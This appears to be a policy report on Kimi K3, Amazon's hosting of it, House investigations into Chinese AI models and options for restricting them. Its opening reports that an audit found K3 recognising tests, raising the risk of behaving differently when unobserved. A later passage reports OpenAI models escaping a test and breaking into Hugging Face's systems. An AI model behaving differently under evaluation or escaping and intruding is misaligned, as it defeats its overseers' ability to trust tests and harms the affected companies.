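Customers and cloud providers can test K3 before relying on it, but an audit by Anzen Research, which tests AI models for safety, found that K3 nearly always recognised when it was being tested. A model that can do this might behave well during a test and differently afterwards, so a good result is less reassuring. This awareness doesn't prove deception, because Anzen also found it in cases where K3 did nothing wrong.

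K3's scores for misaligned behaviour and for persuasion also changed several-fold between two configurations. Some of its apparent refusals came from the hosting company's filters, not from K3. A bank therefore can't assume that K3 will behave on Bedrock as it did in a test on another company's service. It needs to repeat the test on Bedrock with the settings and tools its staff will use, and again if it moves to K3.1 Pro.

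## What has Congress investigated, concluded and proposed?

Two House committees spent seven months investigating American companies that use Chinese AI models. On 20 November 2026 their chairmen recommended keeping such models out of federal work and out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, such as power grids. None of the three companies the committees studied was a cloud provider. No member of Congress appears to have publicly addressed Moonshot's talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, or the launch of Kimi K3 on Amazon Bedrock. Members proposed bills this year on distillation and Chinese open-weight models, but none appears to have become law.

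### How the committees chose Airbnb, Cursor and DoorDash

Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, opened the inquiry on 29 April, eleven weeks before Moonshot announced K3. The inquiry covered open-weight models and Chinese models that customers reach over the internet, and the chairmen named Moonshot as one of four developers of concern, according to the Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026).

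The chairmen first wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Airbnb had said publicly that it relied on Alibaba's Qwen models because they were "fast and cheap". Anysphere had reportedly built Composer 2, the main model in Cursor, on a Moonshot model. They added DoorDash in late July, after its founder Andy Fang posted on X that the company gave lower-level AI work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, according to CNBC, as cited in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026).

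The committees therefore studied companies whose use of Chinese models was already public. They could also have picked the crypto company Coinbase or the AI start-up Lindy, whose heads had praised Chinese models for cutting costs, according to Slashdot's summary of CNBC's reporting. The chairmen fairly describe their three cases as "illustrative, not exhaustive", but well-publicised cases can't show how many other companies use Chinese models quietly.

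The chairmen's tone softened during the inquiry. In April they told Airbnb that companies like it were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". Moolenaar said Airbnb and Anysphere had built on "Chinese Communist AI models" and were threatening critical infrastructure (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). In July they wrote to DoorDash that companies had practical reasons to use these models, including lower costs and less reliance on a few closed developers, and called for "appropriately tailored safeguards" in sensitive uses (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026). Their final recommendations are closer to the July letter.

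### What the companies told the committees

All three companies provided documents and briefed committee staff. Airbnb said it ran customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

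DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had tested, or at least downloaded, models from six or more Chinese companies. It had deployed 25 families of Chinese models in what it called a "non-trivial" way, meaning that each had cost at least $5,000 to run. Together, the 25 families could have cost as little as $125,000, a small sum for a company of DoorDash's size, although the total could be far higher.

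Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and had paid none of them anything.

Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, is the most awkward case because its customers didn't know they were buying a product built on a Moonshot model. It sold Composer 2 under its own name, and the public learned about the underlying model only when an independent developer identified it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). SpaceX, whose AI business makes the Grok models, has agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion, so Cursor may eventually be able to build on an American model.

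### What the chairmen concluded

Garbarino and Moolenaar published a 50-page report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, with a classified annex. It has five main findings.

The chairmen first concluded that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use is hard to track. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model website over the preceding year. Downloads reflect interest more than use, since one engineer may download ten models and keep none, while Airbnb can serve 80,000 exchanges a day from a single download. In April the chairmen had cited an estimate that Chinese models' share of the world's AI work rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% a year later.

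They also found that companies choose these models for good commercial reasons. In the most recent independent ranking they reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

In their third finding, on how Chinese developers caught up, the chairmen pointed to distillation and to American companies that sell labelled training data to Chinese laboratories. People have sorted or marked the examples in this data so that a model can learn from them. The chairmen cited a Forbes report that these sales are worth about $500 million a year. The sales complicate the accusation of theft, because Chinese developers have paid for some of the American help they get.

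In its fourth finding, the House Homeland Security Committee describes a deliberate Chinese strategy. It says China's State Council ordered the creation of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that researchers at a state academy described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". State funds and subsidised computing help Chinese developers keep prices low despite heavy losses.

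Finally, the chairmen warned that the security risks are growing as Chinese models improve. Some of their evidence comes from Chinese military purchasing. In July a tender for a People's Liberation Army cyber training centre required DeepSeek, and another military project asked for models from four Chinese developers. The committees noted that large American companies use some of the same model families. The Chinese military's interest in these models is weak evidence of danger to those companies, because any army can download open-weight models, including American ones.

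### What they recommended

The 12 recommendations fall under five headings: build an American alternative; know what is running; share threat information and strengthen defences; impose costs on illicit extraction; and set durable rules and work with allies.

The strictest proposal would bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow process for waivers. A company could then no longer use K3 on Bedrock to write software for a government department. The chairmen would also keep Chinese models out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The scope of that restriction would depend largely on what counts as high-risk. Hospitals are part of critical infrastructure in the United States, but using K3 to summarise letters is much less risky than letting it adjust medical equipment.

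They also proposed an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product, and a standard for recording where each model came from. With such a list, Cursor's customers would have known about the Moonshot model without waiting for an outside developer to find it. Another proposal is for the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically.

Both chairmen are Republicans, and no Democrat appears to have signed the report, though this doesn't mean Democrats oppose it. Democrats are sponsoring related legislation, and members of both parties took part in a July exercise about AI-enabled cyberattacks.

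### Cloud companies, K3's licence and revenue sharing

The report's headings do not mention cloud companies, but its fourth finding includes the claim that "the monetization phase has begun". In their foreword, the chairmen warn that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. K3's licence has this requirement, though the foreword does not name K3 when describing those licences. The news reports by IANS and Bot Mutiny do not mention Amazon's deal, and neither does *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

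The committees were fairly positive about hosting in general, accepting that running a Chinese model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. Amazon could cite this to defend its K3 service, as long as its contract prevents Moonshot from receiving prompts.

The K3 deals differ from the case studies, however. Airbnb and DoorDash used free weights and paid the Chinese developers nothing, whereas Amazon very probably pays Moonshot a share of its revenue from K3. The chairmen wrote in July that they were examining how Chinese models were "made available to companies in the United States", a description that fits Amazon's Bedrock service.

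Amazon could also have helped with the committees' main complaint, that use of Chinese models is hard to track. It bills for every token, so its records would show how many American businesses pay to use each Chinese model and how much they pay. That is better evidence of use than a count of downloads. The chairmen do not seem to have explained why they didn't include a cloud company in their case studies.

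Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, came closest to the subject. In a letter of 29 July, he objected to Microsoft considering DeepSeek as an alternative model for its own Copilot Cowork product, according to IANS's *US senator warns against Chinese AI models* (2026). He wrote the letter four weeks before Reuters reported the K3 talks, however, and was concerned with what Microsoft might build into its software, not with payments to a Chinese developer.

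### Could Chinese models become the next Huawei?

The chairmen mainly argue that Chinese AI is spreading the way Huawei and ZTE equipment did. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that the two companies' equipment threatened American telephone networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it, and that work is still unfinished. In August, *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that another House investigation had found that Chinese telecoms companies had kept footholds in American networks.

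The chairmen think AI could be worse, because companies can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it in other products.

**Replacing a model.** The comparison with phone networks is weak here, because a phone company had to buy new radios and send crews up its towers, while DoorDash told the committees it could move most of its uses of Chinese models elsewhere almost immediately. The committees' widely quoted figure of six months was DoorDash's upper estimate for one model it had built into a larger system.

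Switching would be even easier for a company that uses K3 on Bedrock, because Amazon offers dozens of other models through the same service. The company's engineers would need to choose another model, rewrite some prompts and test the results. They would have more work if they had trained K3 on the company's own data. Companies that use AI have to do some of this regularly anyway, because new models come out so often. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro less than three months after K3's weights, while a phone company expects to keep a radio for many years.

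The chairmen's argument is much stronger on the difficulty of finding a model. An inspector can recognise a Huawei radio by looking at it, but a Chinese model is harder to spot inside other software. For example, an insurer might buy claims software from a small company that built it on another company's coding model, which was based on Kimi. The insurer and the small company might both be unaware that they are using a Chinese model.

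K3 is easier to find on Bedrock, where Amazon sells it under the K3 name and knows which accounts use it. If the government restricted K3, Amazon could write to those customers the same day, but it could not tell who had bought their products. Moonshot's licence helps a little because it requires the largest commercial products to display the name "Kimi K3". The committees also want this disclosure, though for different reasons than Moonshot.

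The chairmen warn that models that are cheap to adopt can become expensive later. Moonshot tightened its licence terms between Kimi K2 and K3, but a developer normally can't impose new terms on people who already have an older model under a looser licence. A company that dislikes K3's licence can keep using K2, which will gradually fall behind, or switch to another developer. Moonshot's power to raise prices depends on having a better model than its competitors, including other Chinese developers.

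The chairmen say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such a restriction could stop Americans from getting the next Kimi model, but it couldn't remove K3 from computers that already have it.

Beijing could disrupt the K3 service on Bedrock more easily than a downloaded copy, because Amazon needs an agreement with Moonshot to sell the service. If Beijing ordered Moonshot to end that agreement, Amazon might have to stop selling it, depending on the contract. A bank that ran K3 for its own staff on rented chips could continue under the public licence. The hosting deals may therefore give Beijing slightly more influence over American users than free downloads do, although hosting is safer for the bank in other ways.

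| | Huawei equipment | Chinese model inside a renamed product | K3 on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the government find it? | Usually, by inspecting the network | Often not | Yes, from Amazon's records |
| How hard is it to replace? | Years of work and billions of dollars | Almost immediate to several months | Usually easy, harder for customised versions |
| Could China cut it off? | It could withhold parts and updates | Not the copy already in use | Perhaps, by ending Moonshot's agreement with Amazon |

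A single company can usually switch models, but thousands of companies would find it harder to switch at once if American developers sold nothing comparable at a similar price. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues more broadly that wide adoption of Chinese AI gives the Communist Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes another advantage for China. Cheap open models help Chinese companies put AI into factories, logistics and robots, and China's manufacturing dominance and open-model strategy then strengthen each other. Hosting K3 for an American hospital adds little to this advantage, especially if Moonshot never sees the hospital's data.

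### The case for an American open-weight model

Garbarino and Moolenaar argue that American developers have yet to match the price, performance and flexibility that draw businesses to Chinese models. When they released the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they said they didn't want American companies to have to choose between expensive or restricted American models and cheap Chinese ones.

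Other Republicans agree. Cotton told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that customers at home and abroad would prefer an American option if they had one. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reported that two senior House Republicans had asked the president to back low-cost American models. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that the report was important because it explained the risk of not competing seriously in this market. He expected companies to keep ignoring security "in pursuit of a lower front end cost".

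A strong American open-weight model seems the most useful idea in the report for anyone worried about K3. It would give Amazon a reason to refuse Moonshot's terms, and it would attract companies that a ban covering federal contractors would not reach. The chairmen give the idea only about one of their twelve pages of recommendations.

A developer that spends billions on a model and then gives away the weights needs some way to earn the money back, and American developers have mostly kept their best models closed. The government could pay part of the cost. An American developer could also let most people use the model free and charge the big cloud providers, as Moonshot does.

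### How companies and Chinese commentators replied

DoorDash told CNBC in the summer that it "proudly supports American AI leadership" and looked forward to explaining how it used AI safely, including American models. It didn't promise to stop using Chinese models. None of the three companies immediately responded when Smalley asked about the November report.

Chinese commentators attacked the inquiry as soon as the DoorDash letter became public. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance in Beijing, called it "brazen interference in companies' normal commercial decisions" and predicted higher costs for American companies and consumers. Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies said politicians were using national security as a pretext, partly to protect leading American AI companies from cheaper competition.

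Xiang is probably right about costs, at least for companies that had to give up a cheap model, and the chairmen accept that price is a large part of the appeal. Li's charge of protectionism is more plausible than it may look, because an inquiry into why companies don't buy American will tend to help American sellers. But neither addressed the problem of hidden models. Cursor's customers had a legitimate interest in knowing what was in Composer 2, whatever the politicians' motives. And the chairmen's main restrictions would leave most private companies free to use Chinese models.

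### Proposals from senators and the state of the bills

Cotton wanted the administration to extend its restrictions beyond DeepSeek and ban all federal contractors from using additional Chinese models. He was especially concerned about Cursor, because large defence contractors use it to write military software.

Some of Cotton's evidence is shaky. He cited an estimate that nearly 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models, which looks too high for start-ups as a whole and may apply only to those that use open-weight models. He also claimed that Chinese models write less secure code for American users, but CrowdStrike's best-known experiment found a difference for a user in Tibet, and only in one DeepSeek model.

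The administration has since moved closer to Cotton's position. In October, the Department of Homeland Security ordered all federal civilian agencies to keep DeepSeek technology off their IT systems (House Select Committee on China, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026). The order does not appear to cover K3.

Congress has concentrated more on distillation. In July, Senators Adam Schiff (D-California) and Jim Banks (R-Indiana) and Representatives Bob Latta (R-Ohio) and George Whitesides (D-California) prepared a bill. It would treat the copying of American models as a security threat and exempt AI companies from antitrust law so that they could respond together, according to International Business Times' *U.S. Companies Claim China Is Using Their Tech To Build AI Models* (2026). Joint action might help, because a network that Anthropic blocks can move to another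 developer. OpenAI also found that distillation continued in new forms after it took countermeasures, The Edge Singapore reported.

Moolenaar had earlier cosponsored a House bill to set up a government process for deterring Chinese AI theft. He also welcomed the House Foreign Affairs Committee's bipartisan approval of a set of export-control measures (the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*).

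A separate bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones was moving forward in early September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). It is the closest to a disclosure bill, but it would publicise the models' risks rather than make companies reveal that they use them. No legislation requiring the chairmen's AI bill of materials seems to have followed their report so far.

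| Proposal | Likely effect on K3 and its American users | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Schiff, Banks, Latta and Whitesides bill on distillation | American developers could work together to stop Moonshot copying them | Not law |
| House bill to deter AI theft, cosponsored by Moolenaar | The government might act against Moonshot | Not law |
| Bill promoting American open-source models | More competition for K3 and more publicity about its risks | Not law |
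| Cotton's wider ban on contractors | Contractors would lose K3 if the ban named Moonshot | Proposed in a letter |
| AI bill of materials | Buyers could see which products contain K3 | Recommended by the two chairmen |

Neither these measures nor Moolenaar's bipartisan bill on remote access to chips would directly prohibit Amazon from hosting K3 or paying Moonshot.

The bills also have little time left. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared House committees over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

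## Could the government ban Chinese open-weight models, and should it?

The government could probably use the Commerce Department's existing powers to bar American clouds from selling access to Chinese models. A ban on possessing or using the weights would be much harder to enforce and easier to challenge in court. The Trump administration considered several restrictions in July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and then backed away. By early December it had not stopped private companies from using Chinese models, though officials were discussing a rule that would make companies disclose that they use them.

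A ban on American clouds hosting K3 would be the easiest to enforce, but it would be awkward to justify because using K3 through those clouds can keep customers' data out of China.

### The push for a ban in July 2026

Four days after the K3 announcement, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials were reviving efforts to keep Chinese models out of American companies. They had considered four measures in 2025. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese developers to the Entity List and circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at open-weight models. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered publishing a warning. The White House also considered an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any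 breach.

That order would have been close to a ban. No cloud can guarantee that K3 has no backdoor, and Moonshot supplies the model without any warranty, so Amazon would have had to bear all the risk.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four ideas. By July 2026 some of them had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and the officials most worried about national security had become more vocal. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, still objected, writing on X that the leading closed developers wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

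The New York Times later published a fuller account, which The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Bessent and Commerce Secretary Lutnick spent weeks debating whether to intervene. Five of the newspaper's sources said the options included sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American clouds doing business with the Chinese developers. The cloud ban would have ended Moonshot's talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. It is unclear which of the three officials, if any, favoured it.

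Technology companies protested, and the administration turned to making American models more competitive. In early August the White House settled on a framework under which developers voluntarily submit closed models for review before release, but it does not cover open models. Joseph Hoefer, of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

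Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* on 24 July that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List. But by mid-October it had listed none over distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

In November the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a milder measure, which would require companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, attributes this to three people. Officials hoped to discourage use of the models without angering industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

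| Measure discussed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Entity List entry or sanctions for Moonshot | No public action |
| Supply-chain rules against Chinese models | No published rule |
| Executive order making hosts liable | No order |
| Ban on clouds dealing with Chinese developers | No ban, and Amazon has sold K3 since September |
| Warning from the security agencies | A September advisory, but only on distillation |
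| Limits on government use | Bans aimed mainly at DeepSeek |
| Public disclosure by companies | Under discussion |

### How the ICTS rules work

The draft supply-chain rules of 2025 probably relied on the Commerce Department's powers over information and communications technology and services (ICTS). These powers stem from a national emergency President Trump declared in May 2019 over technology from foreign adversaries. They suit a hosting ban better than the Entity List, which restricts what Americans supply, because they restrict what Americans acquire and use. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an article by a former State Department official, points out that Commerce could use the ICTS powers to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese developers' own services.

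The department can examine a single deal or company in these steps:

1. It opens a review, either on its own initiative or because another agency has asked it to.
2. It checks whether the technology comes from a company that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over, and whether the deal poses an "undue or unacceptable" risk.
3. It consults other agencies, reaches an initial decision and notifies the companies.
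4. The companies have 30 days to object or to propose safeguards.
5. It consults the agencies again, then allows the deal, allows it on conditions or prohibits it.

Moonshot meets the test in the second step because it is subject to Chinese law. The department would not have to prove that Moonshot copied Claude or used illegal chips, but it would have to explain why K3 on Amazon's servers was dangerous.

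The revenue share may make the department's task a little easier. The rules apply to deals involving property in which a foreign company has an interest, which can include an interest in a contract. Moonshot clearly has such an interest if Amazon pays it for every customer. Zhipu's interest in GLM 4.7 is harder to identify because Amazon could take the model under a permissive licence, although Zhipu's copyright might be enough.

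The department normally has 180 days to finish a review, though it can extend the deadline. If it had opened one on 5 December 2026, a decision would have been due in early June 2027. The department could also let Amazon continue under conditions, such as never sending prompts to Moonshot and testing each new version before installing it.

### Kaspersky and connected cars

The department first used these powers to ban a company's products in June 2024, against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. It reasoned that Russian law could force Kaspersky to help the intelligence services, and that antivirus software has privileged access to its users' computers. The decision did not depend on the quality of the software. Kaspersky had to stop new sales in July and updates at the end of September, but customers could legally keep using the software.

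The Kaspersky case is a good precedent for restricting sellers without restricting users, but the danger was different because Kaspersky had a live connection to its customers' computers and could change the software with an update. Moonshot has no such connection to K3 on Bedrock, so the reasoning applies much better to Moonshot's own service in China.

The department can also write a rule for a whole category of technology. In January 2025 it prohibited certain Chinese and Russian software and hardware in internet-connected cars, whichever company makes them. The software ban starts with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030. The rule took more than ten months to write after the department first asked for comments in March 2024, and carmakers then had years to adapt.

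A similar rule for AI would cover Alibaba, DeepSeek and future Chinese developers. If the government acted against Moonshot alone, Amazon's customers could switch to another Chinese model. But the delays that suited carmakers would make little sense for AI models, which developers replace within months.

### Does the law exempt model weights?

The ICTS rules and most blocking sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The President may not use the act to prohibit, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "informational materials" in any format. Congress listed publications, films, photographs, compact discs, artworks and news feeds as examples.

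K3's weights could plausibly belong on this list, which is not exhaustive. Moonshot published them as a file for anyone to read and copy. Researchers study weights to learn how a model works, much as they would study a technical book.

Court rulings on TikTok in 2020 give this argument some support. President Trump used the act against the Chinese-owned video app, and the Commerce Department planned to stop American companies from distributing or hosting it. Federal judges in Washington, D.C., and Pennsylvania blocked the restrictions, partly because people used TikTok to share films, photographs and other exempt materials. The Pennsylvania ruling covered the hosting ban. President Biden withdrew the orders in 2021, so no appeals court settled the question.

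The comparison is limited, though, because the judges protected what people posted on TikTok, not the app's code. Hardly anyone reads K3's 2.8 trillion parameters for what they express, and companies buy access because the parameters make a computer do useful work. The government also banned Kaspersky's software under the same act, so it evidently does not consider all software exempt.

The Treasury has long read the exemption as covering only works that are complete when the parties make their deal. Moonshot finished K3's weights in July, but when a hospital in Ohio uses K3 to summarise a record, the summary does not exist until a server in Virginia generates it. Neither the record nor the summary crosses a border. The exemption would therefore probably protect someone who downloads the weights from abroad better than Amazon's business of running them for a fee. No court appears to have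 decided either point.

Congress could avoid the problem by passing a new law, as it did against TikTok in 2024. That law made app stores and hosting companies liable and did not punish users. It was written for apps where people share content, so it does not clearly cover K3.

### Would a ban violate the First Amendment?

Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, told CNBC that a ban on Chinese open-weight models could raise free-speech issues, according to Slashdot. Moonshot itself would have little basis for a free-speech challenge, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

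Americans who use K3 would have a better case. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad, because the law burdened Americans' right to receive the material. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled that the source code of an encryption program was protected speech because programmers use code to exchange ideas. A researcher who wanted to study K3, change it and publish the result could rely on both decisions.

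The free-speech argument is weaker for weights than for source code, because people write and read source code. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but found that the order targeted what the program did. A ban on hosting K3 would also target what the model does, and selling computing by the token is further from speech than publishing a file.

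The Supreme Court also upheld the TikTok law unanimously in January 2025, but it relied on the government's interest in stopping China from collecting data on 170 million American users. That reason largely doesn't apply when Amazon runs K3 and keeps the prompts. The government would need a different justification, such as the risk of backdoors or hijacked agents, and most of its public evidence on these risks comes from models other than K3.

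Relying on K3's political slant to justify restrictions would be risky for the government, because courts are very reluctant to let officials suppress something for the opinions it contains. The *Test, Standardize, Restrict* article recommends basing restrictions on published tests, partly so that they survive a legal challenge. Its proposed tests cover hijacking and backdoors, but also ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. The government could lose in court if it used the ideology results, even though the hijacking results would help its case.

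A disclosure rule raises a different free-speech issue, since the government would be forcing companies to speak. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld a rule that meat labels show where the animals were born, raised and slaughtered, but struck down a requirement that companies declare when they had not found their products free of minerals that finance war in the Congo. A plain statement that a product uses a Chinese model looks more like the meat label. Officials would weaken their case if they said the purpose was to name and shame companies.

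### What could each measure reach?

| | Ban on possessing or using the weights | Ban on commercial hosting | Duty to disclose a model's origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | Anyone in the US with a copy | Amazon, Fireworks and other hosts | Companies that use Chinese models |
| What it could reach | In principle, all American use | Managed services and catalogue sales | Models hidden inside renamed products |
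| What it would miss | Secret copies and all use abroad | Private copies and foreign hosts | Criminals, and companies that don't know what they run |
| Risk of losing in court | Highest | Moderate | Lowest, if the wording is neutral |

A ban on possessing K3's weights would be the hardest to enforce. The weights fit on a portable hard drive. The government could order American websites to remove them, but foreign sites would presumably keep them, and officials would have to search private computers to find existing copies. Chan called such a ban "ultimately impossible".

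A ban on using Chinese weights would also stop useful work. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company whose website distributes most open-weight models. According to Uren, Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading American models, but their safeguards blocked the attack data. It then ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. A ban on use would have made this illegal, but a ban on commercial hosting would not.

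Hosting is much easier to regulate because a few large companies do so much of it. Amazon has a legal department, valuable government contracts and a record of every customer who pays for K3. An order to four or five such companies could end their hosting of Chinese models within days. Companies that depend on that hosting would have to stop using the models, including Airbnb, which told Reuters that it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers.

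K3's size makes a hosting ban more effective, because few companies could run the model themselves if cloud providers stopped hosting it. A ban would have much less effect on a small Chinese model that runs on a laptop.

Disclosure would cover cases that the other measures miss, such as the Moonshot model inside Cursor. Representative Moolenaar called disclosure "an important step". The former State Department official considers labels meaningless unless the government also publishes thorough tests. That seems too harsh, because a defence contractor that must keep certain models out of its work can use a label even if nobody has tested the model.

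The harder problem is deciding which models count as Chinese. Thomson Reuters uses Alibaba's Qwen but says it has "substantially retrained" the model. A strict rule would require the company to disclose its use of Qwen, while a looser one might let Cursor's maker argue that its own training had turned a Kimi model into something new. The government would also have to apply the rule to itself, since a federal website has used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

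### Where would use move if the government banned hosting?

Many customers would switch to Claude, GPT or another American model, especially those that had chosen K3 for its quality and could afford the alternatives. Others could try American open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron or Reflection AI's Beam. A switch to American models would be the best result for supporters of a ban, though some customers would pay more for the same work.

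A large company that wanted to keep using K3 could rent servers from Amazon and run the weights itself, unless the ban also covered this. That part of the ban would be hard to enforce, because Amazon knows who rents its chips but doesn't normally inspect the programs its customers run, and customers such as banks would object if it started to.

Customers without the staff to run K3 might send their prompts to a host in Europe or Asia. Some would end up with Chinese providers, which can increasingly serve K3 without Nvidia's chips. The day after the weights came out, Feng (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, reported that Alibaba's cloud division said its own AI chips were compatible with K3, and that a system built on Huawei chips can run it too. A hospital that moved from Bedrock to a Chinese provider would replace an American host with a company subject to Chinese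 law. The government could forbid that as well, but it would then need to monitor thousands of customers instead of a few clouds, and customers outside the United States could still move freely.

A hosting ban would therefore reduce American use of K3 and cut off one source of Moonshot's income, but it could leave the customers most determined to keep using K3 with worse data protection.

### The case for limits

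Security officials and lawmakers worry that the government will wait too long to restrict Chinese AI models. Representatives Garbarino and Moolenaar compare the models to Huawei's equipment and to the cheap drones made by DJI, another Chinese company. In their foreword for the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), they describe how police departments, farmers and power companies had come to depend on DJI before the government restricted new foreign-made drones in December 2025. They want limits on AI models while the models are still fairly easy to replace.

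The former State Department official makes a stronger argument against narrow limits. Officials usually want to keep Chinese models out of sensitive work without restricting ordinary businesses, but a defence contractor may later use code that a start-up wrote with one of these models. A rule that covers only the contractor's own use of the models would not prevent this. The contractor could review the code first, though reviewers might miss a carefully hidden backdoor.

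This official nonetheless thinks rushing to ban the models would fail and would start with testing. Microsoft appears to be the only big American cloud that has publicly said it tested a specific Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft now warns in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". The government's CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The official estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust testing programme. Cloud companies would adopt the resulting standards first, federal buyers would follow, and Commerce could then use its ICTS powers against models that failed.

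### The case for open models

Technology companies organised the main public defence of open-weight models. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share an open letter that had 25 signatories, according to Lichtenberg (2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. By 3 August the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 signatories. They included Amazon, Fireworks and DigitalOcean, which all offer K3, and DoorDash, whose use of Kimi the House committees were investigating.

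The signatories argued that open weights let hospitals, factories and small firms use advanced AI without paying top prices for every task. Customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. The signatories admitted that a developer can't recall weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they thought defenders needed models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers could find more flaws in an open model. They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions".

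The letter never mentions China. Most of its arguments apply equally to K3 and to an American open-weight model, so they count against restricting open weights in general but don't address whether American open models should replace Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* argues roughly that they should, and proposes a "safe harbor" for open weights as a response to China's lead.

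Anthropic was the only leading American developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company post on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He is most worried that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for war and repression. In his view, that risk doesn't depend on whether American businesses use the models, and the most dangerous model might never be made public.

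Amodei also fears that criminals will use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and he thinks open weights may make this worse because nobody can withdraw them. But he argues that a ban on use by American businesses would not help, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He would rather keep advanced chips out of China, stop large-scale distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. He disagrees with the letter on one important point: he argues that wide access could easily help attackers more than defenders. In biology, for example, an attacker might work quickly while a vaccine takes years.

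His argument about criminals is the best reason to doubt that a hosting ban would improve security. It doesn't deal with insecure code or dependence on China, which affect legitimate businesses.

### Who would profit from a ban?

Almost everyone in this debate has money at stake. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called it a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) makes a similar point about the ban's opponents. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open model. Replit builds programming tools on other companies' models and wants cheaper models, and its president, Michele Catasta, welcomed the "price pressure" from China.

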